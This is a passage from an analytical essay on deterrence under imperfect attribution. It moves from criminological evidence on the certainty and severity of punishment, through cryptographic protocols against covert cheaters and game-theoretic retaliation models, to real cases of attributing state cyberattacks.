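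Becker also knew that people with experience of the courts thought the certainty of punishment mattered more than its severity. His theory could explain this only by assuming, a little oddly, that offenders like risk, at least over the range of punishments they actually face. A 20 percent chance of losing 50 and a 10 percent chance of losing 100 have the same average loss, so someone who fears the first more must prefer the gamble with the rarer, bigger loss.

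### What studies of crime have found

*Deterrence*, a 2013 survey by the criminologist Daniel Nagin, finds that police presence has consistent deterrent effects, while lengthening sentences that are already long has at most a modest effect. It also concludes that studies of the death penalty provide no useful information about whether it deters.

In a later chapter in *Deterrence*, Nagin gives little weight to studies from the 1960s and 1970s that compared crime and punishment across American states, because crime rates and punishment affect each other, and because locking people up reduces crime even if it deters nobody. He most trusts studies that compare people who faced different penalties but were otherwise alike.

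California's "three strikes" law threatened people who had two convictions for serious felonies with 25 years or more in prison for a third. Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok compared these people with others who had also been tried for a second serious felony but were convicted of a lesser offense. The two groups were similar in age, race and time already spent in prison, but arrest rates were about 20 percent lower in the group facing the long sentence. That is a real effect but a small one for such a large increase in punishment, and Helland and Tabarrok calculated that the extra imprisonment probably cost far more than the avoided crimes were worth.

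Other increases in severity seem to have done even less. Project Exile moved gun cases in Richmond, Virginia, to federal courts, which imposed much longer sentences, particularly on people with felony records. Steven Raphael and Jens Ludwig compared Richmond's gun homicides with those of cities on a similar earlier trend, and adult homicide arrests with juvenile ones, and found no apparent deterrent effect. Florida courts begin treating offenders as adults at 18, which sharply raises the expected punishment. David Lee and Justin McCrary found only a very small drop in offending at that age, which could easily have been chance. Randi Hjalmarsson found that young men in the American 1997 National Longitudinal Survey of Youth did notice the change to adult punishment. On reaching adulthood, they raised their estimate of the chance of jail for stealing a car by 5.2 percentage points on average,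 but their self-reported offending showed no convincing change.

The results for policing are quite different. After German forces occupying Denmark arrested the entire Danish police force in September 1944, robbery rose sharply, while fraud, which officers in the street do less to prevent, rose less. In Washington, D.C., the government raised its terrorism alert four times between 2002 and 2003, each time apparently putting about 50 percent more police around the National Mall, and crime there fell during the alerts. In a randomized experiment by Lawrence Sherman and David Weisburd, some high-crime spots got, on average, twice as much patrolling as others, and calls to the police about crime fell by between 6 and 13 percent. Anthony Braga reviewed nine such evaluations, of which seven found significant reductions and none found much crime moving to the surrounding streets.

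More recent reviews also suggest that the likelihood of punishment matters more than its severity. Chalfin and McCrary (2017), in *Criminal Deterrence*, describe the overall evidence for deterrence as mixed. They find considerable evidence that crime responds to policing and to decent legal work, but far less that it responds to the severity of sentences. The finding about work also fits the inequality, because someone with a good job gives up more by spending time on crime. A newer literature survey by NSI (2024), a research company, ranks the likelihood of punishment first, its speed second and its severity last.

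A few explanations are plausible, and none requires criminals to enjoy gambling. Nagin emphasizes that an arrest alone can cost someone the respect of friends and family, and perhaps a career. Much of S then comes from being caught and doesn't grow with the length of the prison term. Distant years also matter less. If someone counts each year in prison as about 9 percent less bad than the year before, doubling a ten-year sentence makes it seem only about 39 percent worse, while doubling the chance of the ten-year sentence doubles the expected punishment. Mapping Ignorance's *Crime deterrence* (2017), which summarizes Chalfin and McCrary's review, mentions another possible explanation, that people tend to overestimate the chance of rare events, so small changes in a low risk of capture could affect them greatly.

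Severity still matters. *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), from the US Justice Department's research agency, NIJ, calls the certainty of being caught a vastly more powerful deterrent than the punishment. But even certain detection deters nobody when the severity S is zero. In one randomized trial on unpaid court fines, the imminent threat of a short spell in jail persuaded many people to pay. The threat worked because it was both nearly certain and unpleasant. Nagin's evidence fits a curve in which the first increments of punishment add a lot of deterrence and later ones add very little.

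His findings also support only limited conclusions about r. The certainty of punishment depends on the probabilities of arrest, prosecution, conviction and sentencing, and Nagin notes that almost all the evidence concerns arrest. Laws that require judges to imprison people after conviction make the sentence more certain, but the policing studies don't show whether that deters crime.

A bigger difficulty for the timber town is that the evidence for certainty as a deterrent supports attribution after the fact less than it first appears to. Nagin distinguishes police who act as "sentinels", whose visible presence discourages crime, from "apprehension agents", who make arrests afterwards, and he thinks most of the deterrence comes from the sentinels. Faster responses to emergency calls have not led to more arrests, probably because most calls come well after the crime, and he doubts that better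 investigations raise the risk of capture much. Sentinels also deter partly by denial, since officers on patrol can interrupt a robbery.

The studies come from places where detectives rarely succeed, so they don't show that good detectives fail to deter crime. By Becker's figures for 1960, about 15 percent of the major felonies known to American police ended in a conviction, and fewer than 3 percent led to imprisonment, though the prison figure leaves out many juveniles. Nobody has tested what happens in a city that identifies nearly every offender within a week. The inequality implies that such a city would have much less calculated crime, but the existing studies can neither confirm nor refute that.

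Finally, a and r have to be the values the attacker believes, because a risk he doesn't know about can't influence him. The criminology article *Arrested Development* reports that several studies have looked for a link between the actual risk of punishment and people's estimates of it, and that none has found one. This can be reconciled with the policing results, because patrol cars are easy to see, while hardly anyone knows what share of burglaries the local police solve. A town that relies on detectives therefore has to make their record known, since even excellent detectives would deter about as little as having no detectives if nobody knew how good they were.

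### The cost of delay

Investigations take time, which the inequality leaves out. Suppose each year of delay makes a penalty seem 20 percent less bad to an attacker. With a·r at 0.2 and S at 100, immediate punishment weighs 20 against his gain of 10. After three years it weighs 10.2, which still just deters him, but after four it weighs 8.2 and no longer does. A minister who expects to leave office in two years might discount later punishment even more steeply.

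Nagin points out that the effect of delay is unclear even in theory. Anyone would rather pay a fine later, but a person may reasonably want to get a prison sentence over with, and waiting for it can itself be a punishment. Researchers have studied speed much less than certainty or severity, partly because it is hard to measure. NSI therefore ranks speed second on thinner evidence than there is for ranking certainty above severity.

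Delay can also strengthen the threat if it improves attribution. For the same attacker, waiting another year does so if it raises a·r by more than a quarter. For instance, an increase from 0.2 to 0.3 gives an expected punishment of 24 even after the discount. Defenders who expect to find better evidence should say in advance that their response will take time, so that attackers don't assume a delay means they won't be punished.

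### Cheaters in cryptography

Protocols for covert adversaries, who would rather behave honestly than be caught, also deter by the risk of detection. Bidders might use such a protocol to find the winner of an auction without revealing their bids. *Security Against Covert Adversaries* (Aumann and Lindell 2010, the full version of the 2007 paper) expresses the risk as a "deterrence factor" ε between zero and one. If a way of cheating would succeed with some probability, the honest participants catch the cheater with at least ε times that probability. The cheater may still succeed in learning other participants' secrets or changing the result.

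One of their protocols gets this guarantee by spot checks. One participant encodes the computation in scrambled form and could dishonestly encode a different one, so she has to send several copies. Her partner picks all but one at random, unscrambles and inspects them, and uses the remaining copy. If she has tampered with a single copy, she escapes only if it is the one he didn't open. With ten copies, he catches her nine times in ten. After allowing for a separate trick involving the inputs, Aumann and Lindell get an ε of one half with three copies and about nine-tenths with ten. Each extra copy takes computing time, so the designer faces Becker's question of how much certainty is worthwhile.

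Aumann and Lindell also distinguish a version in which a detected cheater keeps what she learned from a stronger one in which she learns nothing. They compare the weaker version to letting a captured bank robber keep the money. The basic inequality likewise assumes that a punished attacker keeps his gain. If he loses it when he is caught and punished, then with d and C at zero he holds back when (1 − a·r)B < a·r·S, so a·r must exceed B/(B + S). For a gain of 10 and a penalty of 100, the threshold falls from 10 percent to about 9 percent. The change matters much more when the penalty is small. With S also at 10, the threshold falls from 100 percent to 50 percent.

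Asharov and Orlandi, in *Calling out Cheaters*, derive the same threshold for a rational cheater in terms of how much she values cheating successfully, behaving honestly and getting caught. In the original protocol, a victim who catches her can't prove that she cheated, because he could have forged the record of their exchange himself. A large company that cheats a private citizen might not care what one citizen thinks of it. Asharov and Orlandi therefore give the victim a certificate that any third party can check and nobody can forge against an honest participant.

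Signing every message is not enough to prove cheating to others, because a cheater who saw that the next check would expose her could stop replying, leaving suspicion but no evidence. Publishing the record might also reveal the victim's own secrets. The solution requires her to commit to signed answers for every possible check before she knows which one her partner will choose, and the resulting certificate reveals nothing about his private data. This protocol is only slightly less efficient than the original. If a cheater gains 10 by succeeding, loses 10 if discovered privately and loses 90 if discovered publicly, then proof that others can verify lowers the required probability of detection, ε, from one half to one tenth, which allows much less checking.

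Still, the parallel leaves out most of what makes attribution hard outside a computer. Participants in these protocols have registered digital identities, so a proof of cheating automatically identifies the cheater, unless the cheater used a stolen signing key. The designers choose ε and publish it in the specification, whereas an arsonist has to guess how good the detectives are. A cheater in an auction also can't destroy the court that would punish them. Finally, the mathematics covers only detection, while r and S depend on reputation and the courts.

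### Repeated attacks and long preparations

Attacks that happen often or take many steps give defenders more chances to catch the attacker. If an attacker could gain 10 and has a 5 percent risk of a penalty of 100, one quick attack is worthwhile, because the expected punishment is only 5. But if the same gain requires several steps, such as buying materials and testing them, and each step carries an independent 5 percent risk, the total risk after n steps is 1 − 0.95ⁿ. That is about 14 percent for three steps and 40 percent for ten. With three steps the expected punishment is already 14, so the attack is no longer worthwhile. Each accomplice also adds risk, because any of them might talk.

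Repetition doesn't deter in the same way if every attack brings a new prize. A burglar who breaks into ten houses also has a 40 percent risk of eventually being caught, but he expects to gain much more along the way, and each further burglary is as worthwhile as the first. If capture also meant losing his earlier takings, the burglar in the example would stop after nine successes because he would have too much to lose.

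Both calculations assume that the risks are independent. A method of hiding that works once may work every time, in which case a thousand intrusions would be no riskier than one. Repeated intrusions can also be riskier than the calculations assume, because investigators who see the same tools in many break-ins can combine clues that would be useless separately. A single decisive attack gives investigators no series to compare. If the attacker also prepares quickly and alone, defenders can rely only on the one-time value of a·r and on whatever he has to lose.

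## Retaliating on uncertain evidence

The inequality in the previous section treats the chance of correct attribution, a, and the chance that punishment follows, r, as fixed numbers. But r depends on the defender, who must decide after an attack whether possibly misleading evidence is strong enough to act on. Her decision depends on what she already believes about everyone who could have done it, so one suspect's habits can change another suspect's risk of being punished.

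### Two suspects

Suppose the timber town's best detectives retire, and only two people, A and B, ever set fires. The remaining detectives find evidence that points to the right person 80 percent of the time and to the other 20 percent. The town values punishing a guilty person at 1 and counts punishing an innocent one as a loss of 3. If the chance of guilt is p, a conviction is worth p − 3(1 − p). This is positive only when p is above 75 percent, so the court convicts only then.

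If A and B are equally likely to set a fire, evidence against either of them is right 80 percent of the time, and the court can convict whichever one it points to. If A becomes three times as likely as B to set a fire, then of every 400 fires, A sets 300 and B sets 100. The evidence points to B after 80 of his own fires but also after 60 of A's, so it is right in 80 cases out of 140, or 57 percent, and the court has to let B go. Evidence against A is now right 92 percent of the time, and A goes to jail for most of his own fires and for 20 of B's.

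B's risk of punishment has fallen from 80 percent to zero, although the detectives are as good as before and B has done nothing differently. A much smaller increase in A's fires would have been enough. The evidence against B drops below 75 percent, and the court stops convicting him, as soon as A sets more than four fires for every three of B's. B can therefore set more fires, up to three-quarters of A's rate, before the court will convict him again, so a town that fails to restrain A will get more fires from B as well.

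### Hiding behind a more aggressive attacker

Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020), in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, analyze this problem for any number of suspects, mainly with cyberattacks in mind. Their game has one defender and several possible attackers. At most one attacker, chosen by chance, gets an opportunity to attack. He knows how much he would gain, x, and he loses 1 if the defender retaliates against him. The defender knows only how likely each value of x is.

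The defender loses K if she is attacked. She then receives a signal, made up of everything she can learn about the event, such as which servers an intrusion came from or the style of the code. One possible signal is that nothing unusual has happened. She then decides whether to retaliate, and against whom. Retaliation is worth y to her if the target is guilty and y − 1 if he is innocent, so she retaliates when her confidence in his guilt is above 1 − y. If y is one quarter, her threshold is 75 percent, the same as the town's court.

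The signal can mislead her by raising a false alarm when nobody has attacked, by showing nothing when somebody has (a detection failure), or by pointing to the wrong attacker (misidentification). An attacker allows for all of this. He attacks if his gain is larger than the amount by which attacking raises his risk of punishment:

x > Σ (πₛ − π₀ₛ) · rₛ

The sum runs over the possible signals s. πₛ is the probability of signal s if he attacks, π₀ₛ is its probability if nobody does, and rₛ is the chance that the defender retaliates against him when she sees it. The subtraction removes the punishment he would have suffered anyway after a false alarm, since that punishment gives him no reason to hold back.

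In equilibrium, each player's behavior is the best response to everyone else's. The attack rates determine how suspicious each attacker looks, the defender's suspicions determine whom she punishes, and the risk of punishment determines the attack rates. If one attacker's gains from attacking rise, he attacks more and looks more suspicious after every alarm. The other attackers can then "hide behind" him, as Baliga and colleagues put it. They look less suspicious and face less retaliation, so they attack more too.

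Baliga and colleagues prove that their game has only one equilibrium, which rules out runaway waves of attacks. The defender's suspicion of each attacker depends on how often that attacker attacks compared with the rest. If all of them double their attacks, each looks slightly more suspicious, because false alarms make up a smaller share of all alarms. In some economic models of crime, by contrast, a crime wave overstretches the police and makes each criminal safer, so the same city can settle into either a low-crime or a high-crime state.

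Attackers with very different motives also end up attacking at more similar rates than those motives would suggest, as B's rise to three-quarters of A's rate shows. A naturally aggressive attacker looks suspicious and has to be choosier, while a timid one is less likely to be blamed. A defender would therefore be making a mistake by ignoring a minor adversary because a major one does most of the damage. The minor one would soon learn that the major one gets blamed for all his attacks.

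### When better evidence weakens deterrence

Some improvements in attribution always help in this model. With fewer false alarms, each remaining alarm is more likely to be real. Noticing more attacks helps too, provided that the newly noticed ones are no harder to trace than the rest. Oddly, a defender can also gain by becoming blind to some attacks. If she notices one attacker's intrusions but is never confident enough to punish him for them, those intrusions only make her less sure when somebody else is guilty. (This counts deterrence alone. A defender who never noticed an intrusion couldn't repair the damage.)

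Better detection backfires when the attacks it reveals are hard to trace. In one of the paper's examples, Iran faces possible attacks from Israel and Saudi Arabia. At first it misses a third of the attacks from each. The Israeli attacks it detects always look Israeli, while the Saudi attacks it detects are equally likely to look Saudi or Israeli. Iran retaliates only if it is at least 75 percent sure who attacked. An attack that looks Israeli has a 76 percent chance of being Israeli, and one that looks Saudi is certain to be Saudi. Iran therefore retaliates in both cases, and each rival attacks only when it has a lot to gain.

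Then Iran learns to detect the Israeli attacks it used to miss, but they look Saudi. At the old attack rates, only 38 percent of attacks that look Saudi are now Saudi, so Iran stops retaliating after them. Saudi Arabia no longer risks retaliation and attacks at every opportunity. This lowers Iran's confidence that apparently Israeli attacks are Israeli to about 62 percent, so it stops retaliating after those too. Israel then also attacks at every opportunity, so Iran deters nobody even though it can detect more attacks than before.

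Better identification can also do harm, even with only one suspect. Suppose North Korea gains one-third from an attack but loses 1 if the United States retaliates, and the United States will retaliate only if it is at least 50 percent sure that North Korea attacked. Suspicious traffic from North Korean servers appears after three-quarters of attacks, and a quarter of the time when there is no attack. In equilibrium, North Korea attacks at one opportunity in four, and the United States retaliates two-thirds of the time when it sees suspicious traffic.

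American analysts then discover a snippet of code that only North Korea uses, and they can find it after a quarter of attacks. An alarm with the snippet is certain proof, but an alarm without it is now less convincing, because a real attack might have contained the snippet. At the old attack rate, the chance that such an alarm is real falls from 50 to 40 percent, so the United States would no longer retaliate. The snippet alone gives North Korea a one-in-four risk of retaliation, which is less than its gain of one-third, so it attacks more often. The balance returns only when North Korea attacks at one opportunity in three, which makes alarms without the snippet convincing enough again. Jurors who have come to expect DNA evidence may reason similarly about a case without it.

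Baliga and colleagues chose these numbers to show that the effect is possible, and the examples don't show how common it is. Their paper does give a general reason to expect the effect when a defender pursues near-certainty. She already retaliates most of the time when she is nearly sure, so becoming surer adds little punishment, while she retaliates much less in cases that fall short of the new standard. Even then, better evidence spares innocent suspects, which could outweigh a modest rise in attacks if retaliation is very destructive.

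### Committing in advance

When the defender decides whether to retaliate, the attack has already happened and can no longer be deterred. She weighs the benefit of punishing a guilty attacker against the risk of hitting an innocent party. Before the attack, she would have liked to promise a harsher response than she will later want to carry out. Governments can make such promises partly binding, for instance by adopting a military doctrine that penalizes commanders who depart from it, or by authorizing commanders to respond without asking.

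If the defender can fully commit in advance to how she will retaliate, all attackers attack less often. Here she hesitates to retaliate only because she isn't sure who is guilty, whereas nuclear strategists worried that a government would hesitate for fear of the other side's response.

Promising more retaliation after every signal is usually the wrong policy. In another example from the paper, an attack can produce a clear signal or an ambiguous one. A defender that cannot commit in advance retaliates half the time after either. If it can commit, its best policy is to retaliate three-quarters of the time after the clear signal and never after the ambiguous one. The threat makes attacks rarer, so a larger share of the ambiguous signals are false alarms, and retaliating after them does more harm.

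Suppose the court in the timber town commits to convicting B whenever the evidence points to him, even at 57 percent confidence, and the threat stops B from ever setting another fire. A's fires still produce evidence against B one time in five. Every conviction of B is now a mistake, and everyone in the courtroom knows it. The judge will want to break the commitment, and if B foresees this, the threat no longer deters him.

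A defender also has to choose whom to threaten. In the equations for the best commitment, the extra retaliation against an attacker depends on how many of his possible attacks are barely worthwhile for him, how strongly the signal points to him, and how much damage his attacks do. It depends little on his overall aggressiveness. In the slides for his talk *Deterrence in Cyberspace*, Bueno de Mesquita contrasts this with the 2018 American cyber strategy, which concentrated on China and Russia. He recommends concentrating on the adversaries whom retaliation is most likely to influence. That makes sense for threats, though a government might still have good reason to spend more of its defensive budget on the adversaries who do the most damage.

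The choice of weapon raises a similar problem. In the model, giving the defender a more destructive means of retaliation always strengthens deterrence, but adding a milder one can weaken it, because she will be tempted to use it whenever she is unsure who attacked. Baliga and colleagues see this as some support for the American policy of 2018 that allowed nuclear retaliation for devastating non-nuclear attacks. The model leaves out the danger of making the first use of nuclear weapons seem normal, a large omission that they acknowledge.

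### Claiming to be strong

The discussion so far has assumed that attackers know how badly retaliation would hurt, but in cyber conflict they often don't. A government can't show what its cyber weapons can do without revealing the software flaws they exploit, which the target would then fix. Governments therefore make claims that nobody can check, which game theorists call cheap talk. Welburn, Grana and Schwindt (2022), in *Cyber Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution and Unverifiable Signaling*, ask whether these claims can deter anyone.

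In their game, a defender announces whether its ability to retaliate is high or low, and it may lie. The announcement can never be fully reliable, because if attackers believed it, some defenders would do better by lying. Complete deterrence is also impossible. If nobody ever attacked, every alarm would be false, so the defender would never retaliate, and attacking would be safe.

Under some conditions the claims carry partial information, because strong defenders always claim to be strong and weak ones only sometimes bluff. In a numerical example in *Deterrence and Cheap Talk* (2019), the working paper that became the article, this lowers the chance of an attack from 77.2 percent to 71.5 percent. The modest reduction comes from admissions of weakness. The attacker attacks 41 percent of the time after an admission of weakness and about 87 percent of the time after a claim of strength. A defender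 who claims strength in this equilibrium retaliates whatever the evidence shows, so holding back doesn't make the attacker any safer. One who admits weakness retaliates only when there are signs of an attack.

In another example, announcements raise the chance of an attack from 26 to about 73 percent and still leave the defender slightly better off. Mistaken retaliation becomes rarer, and the attacks come mostly when the defender can respond well. Welburn and colleagues call this "anti-deterrence" and suggest that deterring attacks may not always be the right goal. But the example assumes that a correct retaliation makes up for 70 or 90 percent of the harm from an attack. That might be reasonable if retaliating means throwing an intruder out of a network before he has copied much, but not if the attack kills people.

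### When blaming the attacker pays

Accusing an attacker isn't always worthwhile, even when the victim knows who it is. Edwards, Furnas and colleagues (2017) model this in *Strategic aspects of cyberattack, attribution, and blame* with an attacker who either is or isn't vulnerable to blame. Blaming a vulnerable attacker hurts him, and the victim gains g. If the attacker isn't vulnerable, because the victim has no suitable response or the attacker doesn't care about his reputation, the victim loses C for the failed accusation. A victim that says nothing loses n, mainly through public criticism.

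A victim who doesn't know which kind of attacker he faces should assign blame when the probability that the attacker is vulnerable is greater than

(C − n) / (g + C)

If C is 10, g is 5 and n is 2, the victim needs to be 53 percent sure. If public anger raises n to 6, the victim needs to be only 27 percent sure. The threshold falls because silence has become more embarrassing, even though the evidence hasn't improved. This is one way a government under pressure could end up accusing somebody on evidence it would have thought inadequate a week earlier.

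A victim who knows that the attacker isn't vulnerable often does best to keep quiet. When Israel destroyed a nuclear facility that Syria was building, Syria had little doubt about who had done it but did not immediately acknowledge the attack, because an accusation without a response would have made it look weak. Edwards and colleagues conclude that better attribution rarely helps such a victim. In the earlier inequality, a is already close to one, and the problem is r and S. The victim can change the attacker's decision only by reducing his gain or finding something he would mind losing.

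A victim can sometimes make attribution easier by holding whoever governs a territory responsible for any attack launched from it. In 2008, the group Islamic Jihad fired rockets at Israel from Gaza, and Israel announced that it would hold Hamas, which governed Gaza, responsible for any attack from there. Israel then needed to know only where a rocket came from. Edwards and colleagues judged in 2017 that Hamas had usually restrained Islamic Jihad. The rule works if those who govern the territory can control the attackers. Some strategists have proposed the same rule for cyberattacks, but Baliga and colleagues object that a server's location is weak evidence of who is using it.

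### False flags and provoked wars

In the town, B escaped because A happened to set more fires. B can also escape by planting evidence against A. Suppose the two are once again equally likely to set fires, and B plants A's matchbook at half of his, which always makes the evidence point to A. Of every 200 fires, A sets 100, and the evidence points to him after 80 of them. B sets the other 100, and the evidence points to A after 60 of those, 50 because of the matchbook and 10 through ordinary error. Evidence against A is now right only 57 percent of the time, and evidence against B only 67 percent, so the court can convict neither of them.

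A benefits from B's forgeries because anyone who is often framed can plausibly claim to have been framed this time too. Such doubt helped protect whoever was behind the Titan Rain intrusions.

In Baliga and colleagues' analysis, a forger prefers, other things being equal, to imitate someone who attacks often, whose methods are easy to copy, and whose attacks are easy to detect and identify. Easily identified attackers are useful to imitate because evidence that usually points to one person reliably is also the most convincing when forged. American officials have alleged that Russian hackers used North Korean addresses, which would fit this pattern because North Korea already had a reputation for cyberattacks.

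The forger in this analysis wants only to avoid punishment, and retaliation against an innocent party is a side effect. A more dangerous forger wants the retaliation to happen. Baliga pointed out to Kellogg Insight that anyone hoping for a war between the United States and China has a strong incentive to stage a hack that looks Chinese. This attacker counts the chance of retaliation as a benefit. If he gains 100 from a war between his enemies, and a forged attack has a one percent chance of starting it, the attempt is worth 1 to him. If the victim has announced overwhelming retaliation at the first sign of Chinese involvement, and the chance rises to 30 percent, the attempt is worth 30. A threat that would deter the Chinese government therefore also gives others a reason to forge Chinese attacks.

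The best protection against a provocateur is a high standard of proof, and a victim who applies the usual standard in a crisis is probably making a mistake. A provocateur will prefer to act when two governments already expect the worst of each other, so evidence that would be good enough in an ordinary year is weaker then, just when the pressure to respond is greatest.

How an innocent state reacts to retaliation also matters. Edwards and colleagues show that an accident or a third party can end a peace between two states if the victim would blame the other state and the other state would find it worthwhile to attack in return. Baliga and colleagues raise the more hopeful possibility, in their conclusion, that a state punished for something it didn't do may do nothing if it can't tell who hit it, which would stop the conflict from spreading. They haven't modeled this, and it couldn't apply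 to retaliation by missile, because the victim would know who launched it.

### What the models assume

None of these models uses data on how often governments misattribute attacks or how attackers respond. Their conclusions follow from assumptions, and Hurel and Mott (2025), in *Rethinking Cyber Deterrence in a Multipolar World*, still describe the effectiveness of deterrence in cyberspace as contested. Baliga and colleagues also assume that the defender would willingly retaliate if she were sure of the culprit. The Stimson Center (2025) doubts this, arguing that effective cyber deterrence depends mainly on political resolve.

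All the models start from a list of possible attackers, and the two-suspect example depends heavily on that list being complete. Let A and B be equally likely again, with no forgeries, but suppose there is a 20 percent chance that a stranger set the fire, and that his fires produce evidence against A or B at random. Evidence against B is then right only 64 percent of the time, and the court can convict no one. The original evidence is enough only if the chance of a stranger is below about 6 percent. The Cold War's list of nuclear suspects was short and complete. The list for a weapon that thousands of people could make would be much longer, and singling out one person among thousands takes far better evidence than choosing between two.

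The attackers in these games weigh gains against risks, and they know roughly how good the defender's evidence is and how often others attack. Real attackers may know much less, although the basic effect requires only that B notice how quickly everyone blames A. Baliga and colleagues allow for attackers whose gain exceeds any loss that punishment could impose. In their model, these attackers strike at every opportunity, which gives cover to others, who may then attack when punishment would otherwise have deterred them.

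Finally, the models assume that the defender always survives to look at the evidence and respond, and that an occasional attack is tolerable. With imperfect attribution, some attacks happen in every equilibrium that Welburn and colleagues find, and a government can tolerate that only if no single attack is catastrophic. In Edwards and colleagues' model, the size of the defender's loss from an attack doesn't affect anyone's decision. In Baliga and colleagues' model, it changes the defender's behavior only if she can commit in advance to a retaliation policy, and a larger loss then calls for a harsher one. But retaliation for a catastrophe would probably be catastrophic too, so a mistake would do more harm and she would want more confidence before acting. She would also lack the record of earlier attacks from which defenders normally learn who tends to do what.

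## Identifying and punishing the authors of cyberattacks

In models of uncertain retaliation, the defender receives a signal that is right a known fraction of the time, but after a real intrusion nobody knows that fraction. Investigators collect incomplete evidence, argue about what it means and give their judgment to someone who must decide whether to accuse a foreign government. They have been doing this since the late 1990s, so there is now a record of how well this works and what happens to the people they name.

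### From traces to an accusation

Rid and Buchanan (2014), in *Attributing Cyber Attacks*, argue that attribution comes in degrees and that much of the work isn't technical, though many people treat it as a technical puzzle that investigators either solve or don't. They describe three levels. At the technical level, analysts ask how the intruders got in; at the operational level, what kind of operation it was and what kind of organization could have run it; and at the strategic level, who was responsible and why. Uncertainty tends to grow from the technical level to the strategic level. Computer records may establish how a program entered a network, but they rarely reveal a motive.

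An investigation often starts with a small clue, such as a network address or a file that matches a known malicious program. Investigators then look for habits. Intruders reuse servers and software because building new ones for every job is expensive, and this reuse can link one break-in to another. Researchers were reasonably sure that the same people wrote Stuxnet, which sabotaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, and Duqu, a later spying program, because the two shared modules that were not widely available. Shared code that hundreds of groups use would have been very weak evidence of a link.

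The choice of target can also help identify an attacker. Stolen card numbers suggest criminals, and one program that analysts found in 2014 searched its victims' files for the word "NATO". Some groups also work regular hours. When American prosecutors charged five Chinese army officers in 2014, they noted that the officers' equipment went quiet at night, on weekends and over lunch, Shanghai time. Millions of people keep similar hours, so this pattern can only be supporting evidence.

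Investigators sometimes have to identify a person before they can link a pattern of intrusions to an institution. A victim can usually tell which air force a warplane belongs to from its markings and flight path, without naming the pilot, but hackers have neither. Rid and Buchanan describe how Nathaniel Hartley, a researcher at the security company CrowdStrike, investigated a nickname that recurred in several intrusions. Registration records connected it to a real man, whose online photo albums included pictures from his office showing military hats and recognizable buildings. Hartley matched these to the Shanghai headquarters of a Chinese army unit. Rid and Buchanan find the case convincing, but they report that other leading security companies are more skeptical of research into online identities.

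Governments can also draw on sources outside the hacked computers. In 1998, American officials discovered that intruders had been copying files from the Defense Department, NASA and several universities, in a campaign the officials called Moonlight Maze. The FBI was overwhelmed at first. Military intelligence then added intercepted communications, human informants and old aerial photographs of suspect buildings, to see whether anyone had recently installed communications equipment. With this evidence, investigators traced the campaign to the Russian government with reasonable certainty. Rid and Buchanan think access to such sources is one of the strongest reasons a capable state does better at attribution than even a very good company.

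Much of the best evidence is secret, so a government that accuses somebody often has to ask the public to trust it. Analysts also have prejudices. Rid and Buchanan imagine Saudi investigators discovering that a few local Shia activists were behind the 2012 attack on the oil company Saudi Aramco. The investigators might be tempted to conclude that Iran had given the orders, even if no evidence connected the activists to Tehran. Linking an attacker to a government is the step that matters most for retaliation, and it is also the step that preconceptions can most easily distort.

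### Does a bigger attack give its author away?

In "Tipping the scales" (2015), the political scientist Jon Lindsay argued that anonymity protects small attacks much better than large ones. Investigating and punishing cost money and effort, so a victim won't spend a million dollars to find out who stole a thousand. When the target is valuable, the victim is willing to pay, and the attacker also runs a bigger risk because an ambitious operation needs more people, more steps and more time inside the network. Lindsay concluded that the threat of punishment probably works for the attacks that matter most and fails for nearly all the others. Rid and Buchanan, looking at the investigators' side, similarly observed that a company that sees no obvious damage may simply improve its defenses and never ask who broke in.

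Punishment deters a calculating attacker when the expected penalty exceeds the gain. If defenders set the penalty at three times the attacker's gain and impose it half the time when they identify him, an attack stops being worthwhile once the chance of identification exceeds two-thirds. If investigators identify the thief in 5% of $10,000 thefts and 90% of $10 million thefts, a calculating thief will commit the small thefts and avoid the large ones. Anyone who then counted incidents would see many unpunished thefts and might conclude that deterrence doesn't work online, because the count would leave out the large thefts that deterrence had prevented.

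The argument has a gap because small attacks add up. The same thief could steal $10 million in a thousand separate thefts. If investigators treated each theft on its own, they would punish about 25 of them, and he would lose $750,000 in total. Lindsay's reasoning covers this case only if someone connects the thefts and treats them as one large attack.

Some well-documented attacks give a rough idea of how long identification takes. The accusations in the table are the first formal ones the United States government made.

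| Attack | Date | Formal American accusation | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destruction and theft of data at Sony Pictures | November 24, 2014 | North Korea, December 19, 2014 | 25 days |
| NotPetya, a destructive program that spread from Ukraine around the world | June 27, 2017 | Russian military, February 15, 2018 | Over 7 months |
| Disruption of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang | February 9, 2018 | Russian military intelligence, October 19, 2020 | 32 months |
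| Theft of about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit | February 21, 2025 | North Korea, February 26, 2025 | 5 days |

Washington eventually named a government in each case, as Lindsay would expect. But more damaging attacks aren't always attributed faster. The White House estimated that NotPetya cost $10 billion, far more than the attack on Sony, yet Washington took much longer to name a government.

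The Olympic case suggests why. The attackers who disrupted the Games' computers during the opening ceremony had planted a false clue in their malware that matched the tools of a North Korean group. About two weeks after the ceremony, anonymous American officials told the *Washington Post* that Russian military intelligence was responsible and had tried to frame North Korea. Within about a month, researchers at the security company Kaspersky had shown that the clue didn't fit the rest of the program. So the false clue seems to have delayed the experts by weeks at most. The rest of the 32 months passed before prosecutors filed charges, which also covered NotPetya.

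This table would not include unsolved attacks, so it can't show how often the people behind large attacks escape. Estonia is a harder case. *Rhetoric over reality* (Broder, 2021) describes how, in April 2007, someone used hundreds of thousands of computers to cripple dozens of Estonian government and corporate websites. The traffic seemed to come from Russia, but no country claimed responsibility. Estonian ministers blamed the Kremlin within days, but a few months later the defense minister conceded that he couldn't be certain. An Estonian court fined one student. The attack affected a whole country but needed little skill or preparation, so it left few of the traces on which Lindsay's argument relies. He is probably right about damaging attacks that are complicated, but his argument is weaker for simple ones.

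### What the accusations achieved

If identification is often possible, a is fairly high for serious attacks by states, and the weak points are r and S. After the attack on Sony, the United States imposed new sanctions on North Korea, which was already under so many that a few more made little difference. In 2018 it charged a North Korean programmer, who has never stood trial. According to the American government, North Korean hackers released WannaCry, which locked up hospital computers in Britain in 2017, and went on to steal cryptocurrency on a growing scale. The FBI named North Korea five days after the Bybit theft, but the money was already moving. Fast attribution evidently did not deter a government that gains a great deal from stealing and has little trade left to lose.

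China had much more to lose. In April 2015, President Obama signed an order that let the Treasury sanction people who launched cyberattacks on the United States, according to *In Search of Cyber Deterrence* (War on the Rocks, 2015). That summer, officials let it be known that they were considering sanctions against Chinese companies that profited from stolen secrets. On September 25, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the two presidents agreed that neither government would steal trade secrets online to help its own companies. The agreement did not cover ordinary spying on governments.

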